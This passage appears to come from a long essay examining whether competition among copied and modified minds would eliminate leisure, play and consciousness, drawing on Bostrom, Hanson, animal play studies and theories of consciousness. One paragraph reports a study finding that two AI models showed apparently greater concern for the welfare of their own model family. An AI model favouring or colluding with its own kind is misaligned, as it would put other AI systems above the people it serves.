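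Bostrom does not find this very reassuring. He contrasts "eudaemonic" agents, which keep consciousness and hobbies, with "fitness-maximisers", which give up whatever doesn't help them gain resources or make copies. Fitness-maximisers might take the eudaemonic agents' property by force or by influencing governments. Even if they never did, they would claim most of the unoccupied universe, and eudaemonic agents would be a shrinking share of the population. Bostrom considers that a disaster too, because most of the resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would support drudgery instead.

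### Why people have leisure now

Populations and living standards have risen together over the past two centuries, which seems to contradict this reasoning. The economist Thomas Malthus (1766–1834) had argued that higher incomes would lead workers to raise more children, whose competition for jobs would bring wages back down.

Bostrom's explanation starts with the mismatch between inherited desires and modern conditions, which he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. People in rich countries choose to have far fewer children than they could support. A couple can also produce only about one child a year. These two limits have let the economy grow faster than the population, and people have used some of the extra wealth to take more leisure.

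Neither brake is necessarily permanent. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would eventually evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control, unless a culture that favoured large families spread first. Copying would remove the biological brake at once, and if even a few uploads wanted many copies, most of the population would soon descend from them. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime", a brief period in which people are rich enough to hold and act on beliefs that don't help them survive.

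Disequilibrium explains why people have so much spare time, but not why they spend it dancing and telling jokes. Bostrom acknowledges that humans already did such things in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. Hanson notes that nearly all animals, and most people before industrialisation, lived close to subsistence, and many of those animals played, so poverty alone doesn't eliminate play. Whether play survives depends on whether it reduces output in the long run, and the premise that it does is the least secure of the four.

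### The upload economy

Hanson's 1994 essay follows an upload, a contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more minds like her. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could start life in debt for its own computer and still be glad to exist.

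Even if other lawyers refuse such offers, copies will keep entering the market as long as a few capable ones accept, until the wage falls close to the lowest that any one of them will work for. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of a single person. Lenders would speed this up by seeking the candidates most likely to repay, who would be capable people with what Hanson calls "extreme and pliable" values.

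Competition from copies would put pressure on leisure. Suppose that running an upload costs 12 units a day and that it earns 1 unit an hour. An upload that works 12 hours a day breaks even. Another, just as productive per hour, works 15 hours and has 3 units left over each day to spend on copies. The copies compete for work until the hourly wage falls to 0.8 units, and a 15-hour day just covers the running cost. The upload that still works 12 hours now earns 9.6 units a day, and has to work longer, use up its savings or run more slowly.

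The example assumes that the three extra hours are as productive as the rest. If uploads became too tired after 12 hours to do anything useful, working longer would bring no advantage. Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gave a lineage the best long-term return, and he counted leisure as one possible investment. He also thought lineages that copied themselves recklessly would eventually lose out.

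In *The Age of Em*, Hanson thinks that once about 1,000 people have been scanned and about 1,000 useful small changes to their minds are available, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Most of the money would go to copies of about 1,000 exceptionally productive people. These copies would tend to be married, religious, conscientious and workaholic, and might work 12 hours of each day as they experience it. Most would be near their most productive age, which Hanson puts at 50 or more.

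Off-duty uploads would enjoy virtual surroundings of great beauty and comfort. But most of the work would be done by "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a working day and retire or end when it is over. Many of their tasks would take about an hour. A spur that ends after its task has no leisure time, so mainly the minority of uploads that continue would have half the day free.

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines an upload that spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work in an excellent mood, but the employer gets a thousand days of work for each day of leisure it pays for. Alexander also imagines running an upload a thousand times faster during its holiday, so that a week off takes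 about ten minutes of real time. This lets the upload return to work sooner, but it should save little money if, as Hanson expects, the cost of running an upload rises in proportion to its speed.

Hanson thinks these lives could be good. The uploads would be poor in that they would have to work most of the time, but they need not experience hunger, pain, sickness or dirt. He argues that productive people tend to be happier, and that a world with so many inhabitants who consider their lives worth living does well by utilitarian standards. He also compares a highly copied upload to a parent who prefers having children to a richer, more leisurely life without them.

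Hanson observes that foragers disliked the way farmers lived, and farmers disliked industrial life. He asks readers to see the uploads' world from its inhabitants' point of view before they disown their descendants, much as one would advise a parent to get to know a disappointing child first. He accepts that some readers may still reject that world, and that they may be right about what their own values require.

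The inhabitants' approval is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Hanson's lawyer agrees to be copied because she judges that the copy's life would be worth living, and some uploads will get this judgement wrong. Competition favours those who accept the lowest wages, including both people who thrive on work and people who overestimate how much they will enjoy it. Stronger selection for willingness therefore makes an upload's willingness a poorer guide to the quality of its copies' lives.

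Hanson also assumed that uploads would arrive before AI could do most human work, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2016. His argument about wages doesn't depend on this assumption, because it applies to any mind that can do a job and is cheap to copy. But his more reassuring predictions do depend on it, because they rely on the workers having human brains that need company and rest.

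### Editing out the rest

Alexander had already argued in Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) that extreme competition, combined with mind editing, must remove everything that isn't maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. Editing matters to his argument because it provides new variation. Without it, selection among uploads can only choose between personalities that people already have, and even the most dedicated human worker probably likes music or misses a friend.

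Hanson suggests that uploads might suppress their sexuality with a change that works like castration, perhaps one they could switch on and off. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander adds two changes that worry him more, one of which is a simulated stimulant. Drugs such as Adderall improve concentration, but they can harm the body and cause addiction. An upload has no body, and its employer could restore a damaged mind from a backup, so the employer would have little reason not to keep every worker permanently dosed. A worker whose thoughts began to wander would get a larger dose.

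The other is control over the part of the mind that produces reward. If uploads controlled it themselves, they could enjoy anything, so whether they had leisure would hardly matter. If their employers controlled it, workers might never want to think about anything except the task in front of them. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between such a society and an economy of only machines trading with one another.

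Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander underestimates how useful human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A mind that wanders may notice a hidden problem or an opportunity. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help with. Hanson adds that Alexander, who wrote long essays while holding a demanding full-time job, was the sort of person an upload economy would want to copy.

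He argues for breaks on the grounds that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, while rest restores about 1 per cent a minute, figures quoted in Alexander's review. A worker therefore needs about one minute of rest for every ten of work, or around six minutes an hour. This need would preserve coffee breaks under heavy competition, but it would preserve novels or football only if they restored people in some way that sitting quietly did not.

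A reader commenting on Hanson's reply argues that a small improvement would be enough to displace an existing worker. Companies would switch to an upload that did the same job with 10 per cent less computing power, and its developers could live well on a 5 per cent licence fee. Many people would then look for the next reduction in computing power, because the reward would be just as large.

How much of their playfulness copied minds could lose depends on how easily anyone could separate play from the abilities that employers want. Hanson thinks brains are too complicated for uploads to lose any major human capacity completely, but he expects their inclinations towards art, sex or parenting to weaken. He thinks the most deeply embedded features would last longest, especially those that support social life. But he limits these predictions to the early period of uploads and offers no long-term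 assurances. Bostrom asks about the long term, when engineers might understand minds well enough to remove play without harming anything else.

### What play costs animals, and what it earns them

Animals offer the best available evidence on whether play pays for itself under competition. To use it, we need a definition of play that doesn't depend on an observer thinking that an animal is having fun. Researchers commonly use five criteria proposed by the ethologist Gordon Burghardt, which Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, in *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, apply to seals and walruses. A behaviour counts as play if it meets all of them:

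- It is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it occurs.
- The animal does it spontaneously and finds it rewarding.
- It differs from the serious version of the behaviour, either in form, for example through exaggeration, or by appearing at a different age.
- The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid, stereotyped way.
- It occurs when the animal is not under heavy stress from hunger, conflict or predators.

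By this definition, a sea lion pup that climbs onto its mother and bites her neck is playing. It gains nothing immediate from the biting, and it starts unprompted and does it repeatedly. It later outgrows the habit, and until then its mother's milk provides the energy.

Play can harm young animals. The biologist Robert Harcourt recorded 102 attacks by South American sea lions on young fur seals. The sea lions killed 26 pups, about 22 of them (85 per cent) while the pups were playing in tidal pools. To judge how much playing there added to the danger, we would also need to know how much time the pups spent doing it. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi also report that young Assamese macaques grow less if they put more effort into playful running and jumping, and that cheetah cubs sometimes hurt each other in play fights.

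If play did nothing useful, we would expect selection to have reduced it. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, reasons similarly that play is probably adaptive because it is widespread despite its disadvantages. But the study also notes that the many theories of what play is for have little empirical support.

Lynda Sharpe tested for several benefits of play in wild meerkats and found none of them, as she reported in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*. Meerkats that played together were no less aggressive towards each other. Play didn't strengthen an individual's ties to its group or make it more cooperative. Young meerkats didn't play more with the partners they would later leave the group with, and play fighting didn't make them better fighters. Yet play clearly used energy. When researchers gave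 meerkats extra food, they more than doubled their rate of play, partly because they had more energy and not just more free time.

However, Fagen and Fagen (2009) studied Alaskan brown bears from 1985 to 1994 and found that cubs that played more were more likely to survive to independence (*Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos*). Differences in the cubs' physical condition, litter size, mothers or supply of salmon did not fully explain this.

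A cub might still play more because it is healthy in some way that nobody measured. Sharpe wrote on her blog, Mainly Mongoose (2011), that a link between play and later success shows only that play *may* have caused it, whereas her own negative results at least ruled out some benefits. An experiment would be more convincing, but she explained in Natural History that even in captivity, researchers have found no way to stop young mammals from playing without disrupting the rest of their lives.

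Other benefits look real but narrow. *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression* reports that piglets which had play-fought with many partners had fewer skin injuries after a later one-to-one contest. Three weeks after the researchers mixed the pigs into new groups, they found only a weak sign of the same effect. Most other measures of a pig's place in the play network did not predict injuries.

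These studies make it plausible that play has a net benefit in some species, but they don't show what the benefit is. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether it would carry over to copied minds, which would live in a different environment.

Burghardt's last criterion is that animals play when they are safe and well fed. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor*, a review of play in captive animals, notes that researchers often treat a lack of play as a sign of stress. If Hanson is right, uploads living at subsistence would not feel hungry or threatened, so scarcity need not suppress their play directly the way it does in meerkats. Selection could still weaken their desire to play over many rounds of copying.

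### When one mind can learn for a million

One popular theory is that young animals play to develop physical and mental skills they will need as adults. That could explain why play in most mammals peaks before adulthood and then declines. If this is the main reason for play, copying removes much of the need for it, because only one mind has to learn the skills.

Suppose mastering some skill takes 1,000 hours of play. Each human child has to put in those hours separately. If an upload plays for 1,000 hours and then makes a million copies of itself, that works out to 3.6 seconds of play per copy. Hanson expects training to work like this, with great effort going into a few trainees and little into anyone else. He thinks children would be rare and often treated like celebrities, since many future workers would remember having been them.

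In such a world, play might remain valuable. Workers' skill would still depend on it, and they would all remember it fondly. But the share of all experience spent playing would fall close to zero, as in Alexander's example of the endless holiday.

Play may also help animals cope with the unexpected. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi explain that an animal playing with an object creates new and uncertain situations for itself, and can test and improve its abilities by dealing with them. They contrast this with exploration, in which an animal tries to find out what an unfamiliar object is. An animal that has just found a melon might explore it, break it open and eat it, while one that already knows about melons might roll it along or try to balance on it.

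Copying is a less complete substitute for play when a problem is new, because nobody has an answer to pass on. One upload could still experiment on behalf of many. But if Hanson is right that engineers can't take brains apart and recombine them, sharing what that upload learned would mean replacing the other workers with copies of it and losing what they had learned themselves. Jobs that change quickly and depend on local knowledge might therefore leave more room for play than standardised ones. Play in those jobs would be much less protected if engineers could move a single skill from one mind to another.

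The social benefits of play might also matter less among copied minds. Play can create and strengthen bonds, and some animals still play often as adults, including bonobos and ring-tailed lemurs, which live in relatively tolerant societies. In Hanson's economy, whole teams would be copied together, so their members would already know and trust one another. They might still need to maintain their friendships, but most teams would end or retire before those friendships had much time to fade.

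### Display without mates

Play and art might also survive as costly signals, like the peacock's tail. Suppose being known as a capable partner is worth 20 units, and writing a witty poem takes a capable mind 10 units of effort and a less capable one 30. The capable mind gains 10 by writing the poem, while the less capable one would lose 10 and so doesn't write it. Readers can therefore infer that the author of a witty poem is capable, and poetry can persist in a competitive population even though it produces nothing else of use.

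Bostrom takes this possibility seriously because such displays, from courtship to the Moon landings, are so common in nature and human history. But he gives three reasons to doubt that they would protect what people value.

The most direct reason to expect less play among copied minds is that they would have no mates to attract. They would still want to attract allies, customers and investors, so their motive to use play as display would be weaker but would not disappear.

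Advanced minds might also have more efficient ways to prove their abilities. Banks already judge borrowers more by their financial records than by their expensive suits. If an auditor could inspect a mind and certify its abilities for 1 unit, the capable mind in the example would gain 19 units from an audit and only 10 from a poem. The certificate would be just as hard to fake, so the mind would no longer have a reason to write poetry for show.

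Finally, a display can require sacrifice and still have no value. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the Pacific Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth. Some gang violence may also serve as a signal. He thinks that even if future minds engaged in display, it could be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

One participant in the *Superintelligence 17* discussion questioned the argument about auditing by asking why men don't already court women with certified accounts of their wealth, fitness and social skills. Others replied that the first man to try it would look strange, and that handing over a bank statement suggests a lack of social skill. People also tend to signal the same quality in several ways, with a fairly good car, suit and house instead of one magnificent car.

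These replies show that display can outlast an easier alternative when others want to know how someone communicates. A joke demonstrates a sense of humour more directly than a certificate does. But this preserves joking only if other minds still care about humour, and an employer who wants accurate accounts may not. Hanson expects uploads to show off less than people do today, partly because they would be poorer and partly because they would know one another so well. He also imagines groups of copies paying their young members to do impressive things that the older ones could then boast about, so that a single performance, like a single copy's learning, could serve a very large number of minds.

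### Minds that enjoy their work

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, is not too worried about the all-work scenario because he thinks someone could design minds to enjoy work without losing much of what he values. He suspects people dislike work largely because modern careers demand planning over much longer periods than human minds evolved to care about. He would be glad to have his own mind altered so that long-term projects felt more comfortable.

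This is a good answer to the fear that the future will be miserable, but a weaker one to Bostrom's complaint that the range of worthwhile activities would shrink. A mind that loved checking the eighth decimal place might be content and still have no friends, jokes or music. Its work wouldn't count as play by Burghardt's criteria either, because it would be fully functional. Some useful work can also be enjoyable for its own sake. Bostrom's list of activities people enjoy in this way includes scientific discovery, which may remain useful for a long time.

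McCluskey's reply also doesn't explain why competition would produce minds that enjoy their work rather than minds that simply do it. *Superintelligence 18*, the next guide in the same reading group, suggests that employers would probably select people who like working, and that uploads would be free of many present causes of unhappiness, such as injury. But it is unclear whether happiness makes anyone work harder. If it does, selection would tend to preserve it, but if it doesn't, using even a little extra computing time would count against it.

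McCluskey acknowledges that tiny disadvantages can add up over enough rounds of copying, even though storing whatever makes a mind value fun should take only a tiny fraction of the resources that intelligence needs. A handicap of 0.01 per cent would take about 92,000 generations to reduce a trait from 99 to 1 per cent of the population. At one generation a day, that is about 250 years, far less time than it would take to settle even a small part of the galaxy.

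Another reason for his optimism is that a civilisation would have nothing left to gain from working once it had turned all nearby matter into the best possible computers and sent out probes to colonise the rest of the universe. Its members could then devote their resources to fun. He cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that natural selection selects for patience. A patient mind that planned to enjoy itself later would work as hard in the meantime as one with no such plans, so it would not be at a competitive disadvantage.

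This would fail if the work never ended. McCluskey says minds might have to defend themselves constantly against hostile neighbours, but he guesses this would happen only at a few boundaries between very different civilisations. Physics might also allow computers to improve without limit. The total amount of fun could then keep growing while becoming a negligible part of all activity.

The patient mind would also have to keep its intention through an enormous number of copies without acting on it. Its behaviour wouldn't show whether the intention was still there, so an error that removed it could go unnoticed unless someone kept checking each copy against the original. Even if the intention survived, acting on it would be safe only if rivals had also stopped competing. Otherwise, the first minds to stop working could lose their resources to those still competing.

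## Would consciousness survive competition?

In the all-work scenario, minds lose their pastimes but still have experiences. Bostrom's other scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", is worse because competition may remove the experiences too. Uploads make a long series of sensible decisions to buy mental functions from others, and eventually there may be no conscious beings left, though nobody intended this.

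### Renting a mind in pieces

The scenario begins with people who upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. As neuroscience and AI improve, technicians eventually learn to isolate a single faculty of an uploaded mind, which Bostrom calls a module, and connect it to other minds. Modules from different brains might need training before they could exchange anything useful. Modules that followed a common standard could work with more partners and would earn more, so standards would spread. If several standards survived, some modules could specialise in translating between them.

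Uploads then start buying mental functions instead of performing them themselves. An upload that already rents its arithmetic might hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally let an executive module scan its goals, manage its assets to meet them, and make its personal decisions. Bostrom compares uploads that keep doing these tasks themselves, and become less competitive as a result, to hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans.

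By then the economy might consist of single modules, vast colonies of modules, and units about as complex as a human mind but organised quite differently. A mind like ours might no longer be the cheapest way to do any task.

Bostrom concedes that the process could stop well before this. A mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, and both might have to fit one particular executive module. Standardisation would then be almost unworkable, and the most efficient unit might be roughly the size of a human mind. The economist Ronald Coase studied a similar question about companies. He argued in 1937 that firms exist because finding suppliers and agreeing on contracts costs money, so a firm does some jobs itself even when an outsider could do them more cheaply. Suppose an upload spends 5 units a day on its own arithmetic and could rent a module for 1. If putting problems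 into the module's format and checking the answers costs another 2 units, the upload saves 2 by renting. If that extra work costs 6 units instead, the upload should keep its own arithmetic.

Bostrom sees no compelling reason to be confident that such costs will stay high. Human faculties may be packaged as they are only because of the limits of neurons. Those limits would no longer apply once engineers could copy modules at will, send high-bandwidth signals between parts of different brains, and build structures that neurons can't form.

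Bostrom then asks whether the replacements would be worth having. Companies and states are complex and contain people, but most of us assume that they have no experiences themselves, and we dissolve them without regret when they stop serving anyone. Similarly, a surgeon who removes a piece of brain to cure epilepsy does not wrong that piece. Bostrom thinks most people would value an alien structure as complex as a brain only if it could have experiences. If nothing in the new economy could have experiences, it would be what he calls an uninhabited society. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he compared such a society to a Disneyland with no children, full of marvels that nobody is there to enjoy.

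Outsourcing mental work doesn't by itself eliminate consciousness. People who use calculators are still conscious, and an uploaded mind that outsourced its arithmetic presumably would be too. Consciousness disappears only if minds can do the work without having experiences, if experience uses extra resources (directly, or because it comes with a design that does), if competitors can give it up, and if nobody stops them.

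### Can minds do the work without experience?

Many philosophers think that, at least in principle, an unconscious mechanism could do whatever consciousness does. In *Why Are We Conscious?*, the economists Bidner and Francois (2025) set out the usual reasoning. For any job that consciousness supposedly does, such as scrutinising a plan before acting on it, we can describe a mechanism that does it equally well, and nothing in the description requires the process to feel like anything.

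We can describe a mechanism for scrutinising plans without mentioning experiences, but Bostrom's scenario requires more than that. Perhaps nobody could build a mechanism that does this without having experiences, or perhaps anything that scrutinises plans well does have them. Competition would favour the mechanism that does the job with the fewest resources, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether that mechanism would have experiences.

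Epiphenomenalists believe that brain processes cause experiences but that experiences cause nothing. On this view, when someone touches a hot stove, nerve signals cause both the pain and the withdrawal of the hand, and the pain does not cause the hand to move. If epiphenomenalists are right, selection cannot favour or oppose experience itself. Experience would last as long as competition favoured the brain processes that produce it.

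According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness arises when a brain broadcasts information across many of its networks at once. When one part of the brain recognises a face, for example, broadcasting makes the result available for speech, memory and planning. Because this is useful, competition should preserve consciousness wherever minds still need to share information in this way. An economy of modules might also have a workspace if a central exchange broadcast each result to all of them. If the modules instead traded in pairs under contract, there would be no general broadcast and, on this theory, probably no consciousness above the level of the single module.

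Integrated information theory is less reassuring. It identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a whole, measured by a quantity called phi. Phi depends on how the physical parts of a system act on one another, so two machines can produce the same outputs even if one has a high phi and the other almost none. Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and Christof Koch have argued that an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious even if it simulated an entire human brain. If they are right, people who uploaded their minds to such computers would lose consciousness before any competition took place, and they would work just as well without it.

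In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka link the origin of consciousness to unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can learn the significance of a new combination of sights or actions, connect it with a later reward, build further learning on it, and revise its value when circumstances change. They think the abilities needed for this kind of learning together amount to a minimal form of consciousness. If they are right, consciousness came with a skill that would be useful to almost any competitor.

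Ginsburg and Jablonka's account gives less reason to expect consciousness to survive among copied minds, because one mind could learn on behalf of a million others. The copies that only applied what it had learned might not need to be open-ended learners themselves. Ginsburg and Jablonka also based their marker of consciousness on animals, so a machine that learns just as flexibly by other means might not have experiences.

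### A test of two theories

Researchers have tested only two of these theories against each other on a large scale, the workspace and integrated information theories. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) worked with supporters of both theories, who agreed in advance which results would count against their own theory. The supporters did not collect or analyse the data.

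The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which appeared for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded their brain activity with fMRI, magnetic sensors outside the head or, in 34 patients, electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the picture was visible.

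Each side was partly right. Areas at the back did stay active, but without the sustained synchrony. The prefrontal cortex did carry information about what people saw, and a computer using signals from electrodes there could tell faces from objects about 70 per cent of the time, compared with over 95 per cent at the back. But the prefrontal cortex held little information about which way a face was turned, and the burst at the end was generally missing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that weak instruments can't easily explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared. It concludes that the larger problem is how researchers measure consciousness.

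The experiment settles less about the future of consciousness than its size suggests, because it tested claims about where in the human brain consciousness arises. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, a theorist could revise those claims and keep the theory's core, the workspace or the integrated information itself, which is difficult to test directly. Uploads and module colonies would have no cortex, so only the core would apply to them. The two camps are still collecting evidence. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe planned experiments on monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

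### Inner lives as a way to find partners

Bidner and Francois accept that conscious experience contributes nothing to a person's work, and look for its value in how people choose whom to work with. As far as they know, theirs is the first formal model that gives phenomenal consciousness an evolutionary benefit and derives the conditions under which it would evolve.

In the model, everyone works in pairs and is by nature either a cooperator or a cheat. People look for partners by describing their inner lives, which nobody else can observe. Cooperators and cheats have different experiences in the same situations. A cooperator might see red both when someone cheats her and when someone cheats a stranger, while a cheat sees red only in the first case. A cheat who wants to pass for a cooperator has to learn what a cooperator's inner life is like, which takes more effort the richer that inner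 life is.

A numerical example shows how this could give consciousness an advantage. Suppose two cooperators who work together get 4 units each and two cheats get 2 each. When a cooperator works with a cheat, the cheat gets 8 and the cooperator gets 1. If nobody has an inner life to describe, cooperators can't find one another, so they die out and the remaining cheats get 2 each.

Now give people a simple inner life that a cheat can imitate at a cost of 3 units. The population settles at two thirds cooperators. All the cheats imitate them, so everyone has a two-thirds chance of getting a cooperator as a partner. The average payoff for a cooperator is

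$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 = 3$$

and for a cheat, after paying for the imitation, it is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 2 - 3 = 3.$$

Everyone gets 3 units where minds without experiences get 2, so consciousness spreads as long as it costs the body less than 1 unit.

The result depends on how much imitation reduces a cheat's payoff. In this example, if the reduction is less than 2 units, cheats drive out the cooperators and consciousness brings no benefit. If it is 4 or more, the cheats disappear and a richer inner life brings no further gain. Bidner and Francois also find that anything beyond the most basic consciousness can evolve only if a cheat gains more from a good partner than a cooperator does, as is the case here (6 units against 3).

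Copied minds would probably not meet these conditions. Bidner and Francois explain that if people could observe each other's inner lives directly, experience would have no remaining benefit and selection would remove it. An upload's mind is a file that someone else could read. Bostrom argued that audits might replace costly signals. If an auditor could certify cooperators, those cooperators would work only with each other and get 4 units each without giving up any for an inner life.

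Imitation would also become easier. A cheat could use 3 units learning to describe a cooperator's experiences and then make a thousand copies of itself, which is 0.003 units per copy. Language models can already describe human feelings convincingly, whether or not they feel anything, because they learned from human writing.

Some uploads would refuse to be inspected. Anyone who can read a mind may be able to steal it, so rivals might keep their minds encrypted and go on judging one another by conversation. That would restore the privacy the model requires, but imitation would still be easy. Uploads might also avoid the problem by working with copies of themselves, whose characters they already know.

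Current AI offers a loose parallel. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found that two of the five models they tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted with more apparent concern for the welfare of their own model family than for that of other families. They measured only behaviour, and they say it is hard to tell whether concern for another model's welfare caused it.

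The model has weaknesses even as an account of human consciousness. Its cooperators need to know which of their mental states go with "seeing red", but an unconscious record of those states could presumably supply the same description. Bidner and Francois raise this same objection against all other theories. They also infer that consciousness requires cooperation outside the family and some kind of language or signalling, which would seem to rule it out in many species. Anyone confident that a solitary animal can feel pain therefore has a reason to reject their explanation.

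### What experience might cost

Competition would favour minds without experience only if experience put a mind at a disadvantage. Wilson claimed that human-style subjectivity makes a mind less efficient in a 2004 exchange with Jeff Medina, a fellow mailing-list member. Medina argued that nobody would gain anything by removing experience from a mind, and pointed out that blind people are not fitter than sighted people. He thought that when experience seems harmful, as when pain makes it hard to think, the problem is the link between the feeling and the behaviour, which engineers could change without removing the feeling. He added that it might be impossible to remove consciousness from a sufficiently intelligent being that reflects on its own thinking.

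Wilson replied that experience as humans know it comes from poor introspection. People can't see how their own minds work, so they receive the results as unexplained feelings. He thought a mind that could inspect itself completely would reason better and have no such feelings. But he accepted that minds could be improved enormously without removing subjectivity.

Medina's example is weaker than it looks, because sight uses energy, and cavefish may have lost their eyes to save that energy. But Wilson's argument is about the clumsy design of the human brain. A mind with perfect insight into itself might have different and clearer experiences, and he gave no reason to think it would have none.

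Nobody knows whether an upload would save any computing by giving up conscious experience, or how much. As with play, even a tiny saving would add up over enough rounds of copying.

Competition could also select against consciousness indirectly. Perhaps experience itself requires no extra resources, but occurs only in a kind of mind that requires many, such as one with a large central workspace. Competitors who switched to a less demanding design would then lose the capacity for experience without meaning to, and might not know that they had.

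### Exact copies and redesigned minds

The best-known argument that a computer could be conscious applies to minds that keep the human design. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, their possible states, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input. It is fine-grained if it is detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of a brain is probably detailed enough.

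He begins by supposing he is wrong: a silicon machine called Robot has the same organisation as a human brain but no experiences. He then imagines a spectator at a basketball game, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms. Surgeons replace her neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same local jobs, until she is physically just like Robot. If Robot has no experiences, hers must disappear somewhere along the way.

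Consciousness might vanish all at once when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. Chalmers considers this very unlikely, because it would be a sharper break than any in the known laws of nature. Otherwise it must fade gradually. Someone halfway through the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would then see only pale pink where the original spectator saw bright red. Yet all of Joe's parts interact as hers did, so he would still exclaim at the vivid colours and, in every way that affects his thinking, believe that he sees them. Joe would be rational and have nothing wrong with his brain, but he would be mistaken about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the chips make no difference to consciousness, which would mean that Robot is conscious.

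The philosopher John Searle suggested that the patient might realise she was going blind and be horrified to hear her own voice reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that this realisation would require a new belief, and that no part of the system is doing anything new that could produce one.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, offers a different response. Suppose an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only living neural tissue counts as brain. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still brain activity. Halfway through, there is no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. He therefore never has dim experiences that he calls bright, and there is no exact moment at which his experience stops. By the end, he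 has no experiences. Mogensen accepts that both of his assumptions, about vague boundaries and brain-wide patterns, are controversial.

If Chalmers is right, a faithful upload is conscious, and competition between unmodified uploads could not eliminate consciousness, however much it reduced their leisure. But he notes that his principle "does not even come into play" if a silicon system does not duplicate the original's organisation. It therefore stops applying to an upload in the outsourcing scenario once the upload replaces its first faculty with a module that works differently inside.

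The puzzle about Joe also doesn't arise for a redesigned mind. Joe is hard to believe in because his experience fades while everything else about him stays the same. Chalmers has no objection to experience fading along with function, as it does every time someone falls asleep. As an outsourcer's workings changed, its experience could fade in the same way.

The mind might still talk as though nothing had happened, since a rented language module could learn from old recordings to describe red uniforms just as the mind used to. Chalmers's argument would then give no reason to believe the description, because the mind would no longer have the organisation that makes being so wrong about its own experience implausible.

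### One step or a million

If consciousness could fade during a redesign, it matters whether anyone could identify the change that removed it. McCluskey distinguishes losing whatever we value in one identifiable step from losing it in a million small ones.

A single step is easier to deal with, because if people agreed on what they valued and could tell which uploads had it, they would know which product to refuse. He suspects that some would buy it anyway, much as people who fear that cameras steal souls tend to stop worrying when cameras become useful. Even a small minority of buyers could be enough for the valued trait to be lost, since their copies might outbreed everyone else's.

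The time available to react would depend on which step removed consciousness. If uploading itself did, McCluskey thinks the unconscious uploads would multiply so much faster than biological humans that nobody could stop them once they reached 1 per cent of the human population. But he expects the first uploads to be conscious and later modifications to bring only small gains in efficiency, which would give the fastest uploads plenty of time to respond.

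For the piecemeal case, he imagines giving up one millionth of the features he cares about in exchange for twice as much of the rest. That is a very good trade, and so is the next one, but someone who makes a million of them has nothing left. For example, he already relies on a GPS for navigation and might next let an AI write his blog. He takes a little comfort from the final step, which would be identifiable again, because anyone about to lose the last thing they valued would have a selfish reason to refuse.

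This works only if the person can still tell what is at stake and act on it. In Bostrom's scenario, an executive module has been making the upload's decisions for some time. If consciousness has vague boundaries, as Mogensen suggests, there may also be no final step to recognise.

Piecemeal loss also makes it harder for anyone else to intervene. McCluskey thinks that global agreements succeed when people agree on what is valuable and how to measure it, and can easily detect violations. To protect consciousness, an authority might have to inspect almost any piece of software and understand it well enough that its owner couldn't disguise a shortcut. It would also need to know which shortcuts remove consciousness.

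### The dispute over today's AI

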